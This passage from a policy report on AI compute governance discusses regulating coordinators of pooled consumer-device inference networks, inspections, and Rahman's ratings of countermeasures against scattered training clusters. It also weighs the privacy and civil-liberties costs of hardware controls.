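All of this depends on a company that can see the work, and no company can see the work done on a home computer. For a pool of exempt devices, the nearest equivalent is the coordinator, which decides which device answers which question. It could be a carmaker, the developer of a phone app or the operator of a volunteer network. Regulating the coordinator has several advantages over regulating the devices. Officials could inspect one company instead of a million cars. The coordinator already knows how many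 devices are available and how much work each has done, because it needs those records to distribute the work and pay the owners. Owners outside a pool would have nothing to do, and those in one would need no monitoring software beyond the program they had already installed.

A coordinator would have to register once its devices passed the threshold. It could report each month how many devices it had, their combined speed and the total tokens they had produced. Inspectors could check the reports by enrolling their own devices. If 100 test phones received one in every 10,000 of the questions the coordinator billed for, and the coordinator gave all phones about the same amount of work, the pool would contain about a million phones, and a coordinator that had reported 50,000 would have to explain the difference.

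Apple and Google could also ask for proof of registration before accepting a phone app that runs AI work for strangers. PCs have no equivalent check, because owners can install programs from anywhere.

This approach is weakest against open-source networks in which the devices find each other. Napster, a music-swapping service, ran central servers that a court could reach, and it shut down in 2001 after the court ruled against it. BitTorrent, released the same year, has no central server and is still in use. A pooled AI network could survive in the same way, although it would have to keep attracting members, and few volunteer projects have grown very large. If it paid its members in cryptocurrency, governments could pressure the exchanges where people convert their earnings into ordinary money.

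This check also fails if the coordinator's own government is helping. A state could order a carmaker to secretly run an AI service on the cars in its territory, and no local official would ask for the service's registration. Other countries could still regulate the company's cars on their own roads. They could also compare the computers in its cars with what driving requires, and question any excess, such as a kilowatt of AI hardware in a family car.

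### Inspections and Rahman's ratings

Inspectors can confirm that a room contains 40 workstations, but they usually learn little about what those machines did last week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though labour-intensive. Inspecting a home is nearly pointless because the inspector would probably find one legal gaming PC, and the only sign that it belonged to a pool would be a program the owner might have removed. Inspectors should concentrate on commercial buildings where electricity use, sales reports or an informant gives them a reason to look.

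Rahman rated six ways of catching developers who train a model on scattered clusters. The ratings are his own judgements and concern data-centre chips. The last column of the table addresses whether each method would work against inference on consumer devices that people already own.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Rahman recommends it | For inference on devices already in homes |
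|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No | No, because text needs so little |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No | No, because it looks like ordinary chatbot use |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes | No, except for new AI desktops |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes | Yes, if a company runs the pool |
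| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Only for machines with one owner or at one site |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Only where many machines are together |

Rahman rates a chip registry highly because evaders who train on scattered clusters waste computing power and so need more chips, which makes them more likely to have some that the registry tracks. It would also be a warning if many registered chips stopped reporting their location. Governments have no such registry of the gaming PCs already in use, and to create one they would have to ask hundreds of millions of people to declare their PCs.

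Whistleblowing is the check that weakens least when the computing moves from scattered clusters to consumer devices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Senate has passed a bill to create a similar scheme for chip smuggling. Rahman expects this to work well against scattered clusters because hundreds of sites need a large staff to install and maintain them, and any employee could report the operation. A pool of consumer devices needs far fewer people, since the owners look after their own machines. But a carmaker could hardly run a secret inference service on two million cars without its engineers knowing. A volunteer network might have no employees at all, although one with open membership would also struggle to stay secret.

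Rahman cites a precedent for short-notice inspections: from 2011, the United States and Russia visited each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Such visits suit a small number of known or suspected sites, but they could also help against a state that fills a thousand server rooms, because one discovered room can provide evidence about the others. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since a network designed to tolerate failures would keep working if it lost them one by one.

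### Privacy and civil liberties

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and running a model on their own laptops is among the best ways to keep those questions private. Monitoring software on the laptops would weaken that protection even if no official ever read its records, because the owners couldn't be sure of that.

CNAS supports hardware controls but acknowledges the Clipper chip as a bad precedent. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in the early 1990s to encrypt communications, with a back door that let government officials read them. CNAS says hardware controls don't have to work this way. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, accepts only legitimate operating systems while protecting the owner's data. Secure hardware could also confirm one fact, such as how much computation a chip had done, without revealing anything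 else. CNAS adds that the alternative might be worse, because governments without such tools could turn to intrusive surveillance as AI becomes more dangerous.

This is a good reply for data centres, which are CNAS's subject, but it is less convincing for homes. Apple's module helps to protect the owner from thieves and malicious software, while a treaty's would restrict what the owner could do. Honest owners would have to accept those restrictions, and determined evaders would look for a way around them. CNAS also says that manufacturers don't usually design commercial modules to resist a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that recent tests of secure areas built on TrustZone, a technology common in phones, still found design flaws and crashes.

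Licences also give somebody the power to switch off other people's computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would not accept one authority holding this power. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. If the power extended to consumer products, a thief who obtained the signing keys might be able to stop millions of phones or cars.

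Opponents may also fear that controls on large chips will spread to small ones. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced graphics processors, and that the system would check for the licence before a chip could connect. This could affect gamers, depending on how "advanced" is defined, because gaming cards are similar to older data-centre chips. A treaty could address the fear by stating that exempt devices need no licence and carry no reporting hardware. Governments would give up very little, because these controls would be least effective on such devices.

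Rules for coordinators are easier to reconcile with privacy, but they need limits too. A coordinator can report how many tokens it produced without keeping the text, and it need only identify customers who use a lot of computing power. The rules should also apply to running a pool rather than to publishing the software for one. A US appeals court held in 2000 that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code, so US courts might strike down a ban on publication. Someone could then legally release a pooling program and let strangers run it, and regulators would have to pursue the heaviest users instead.
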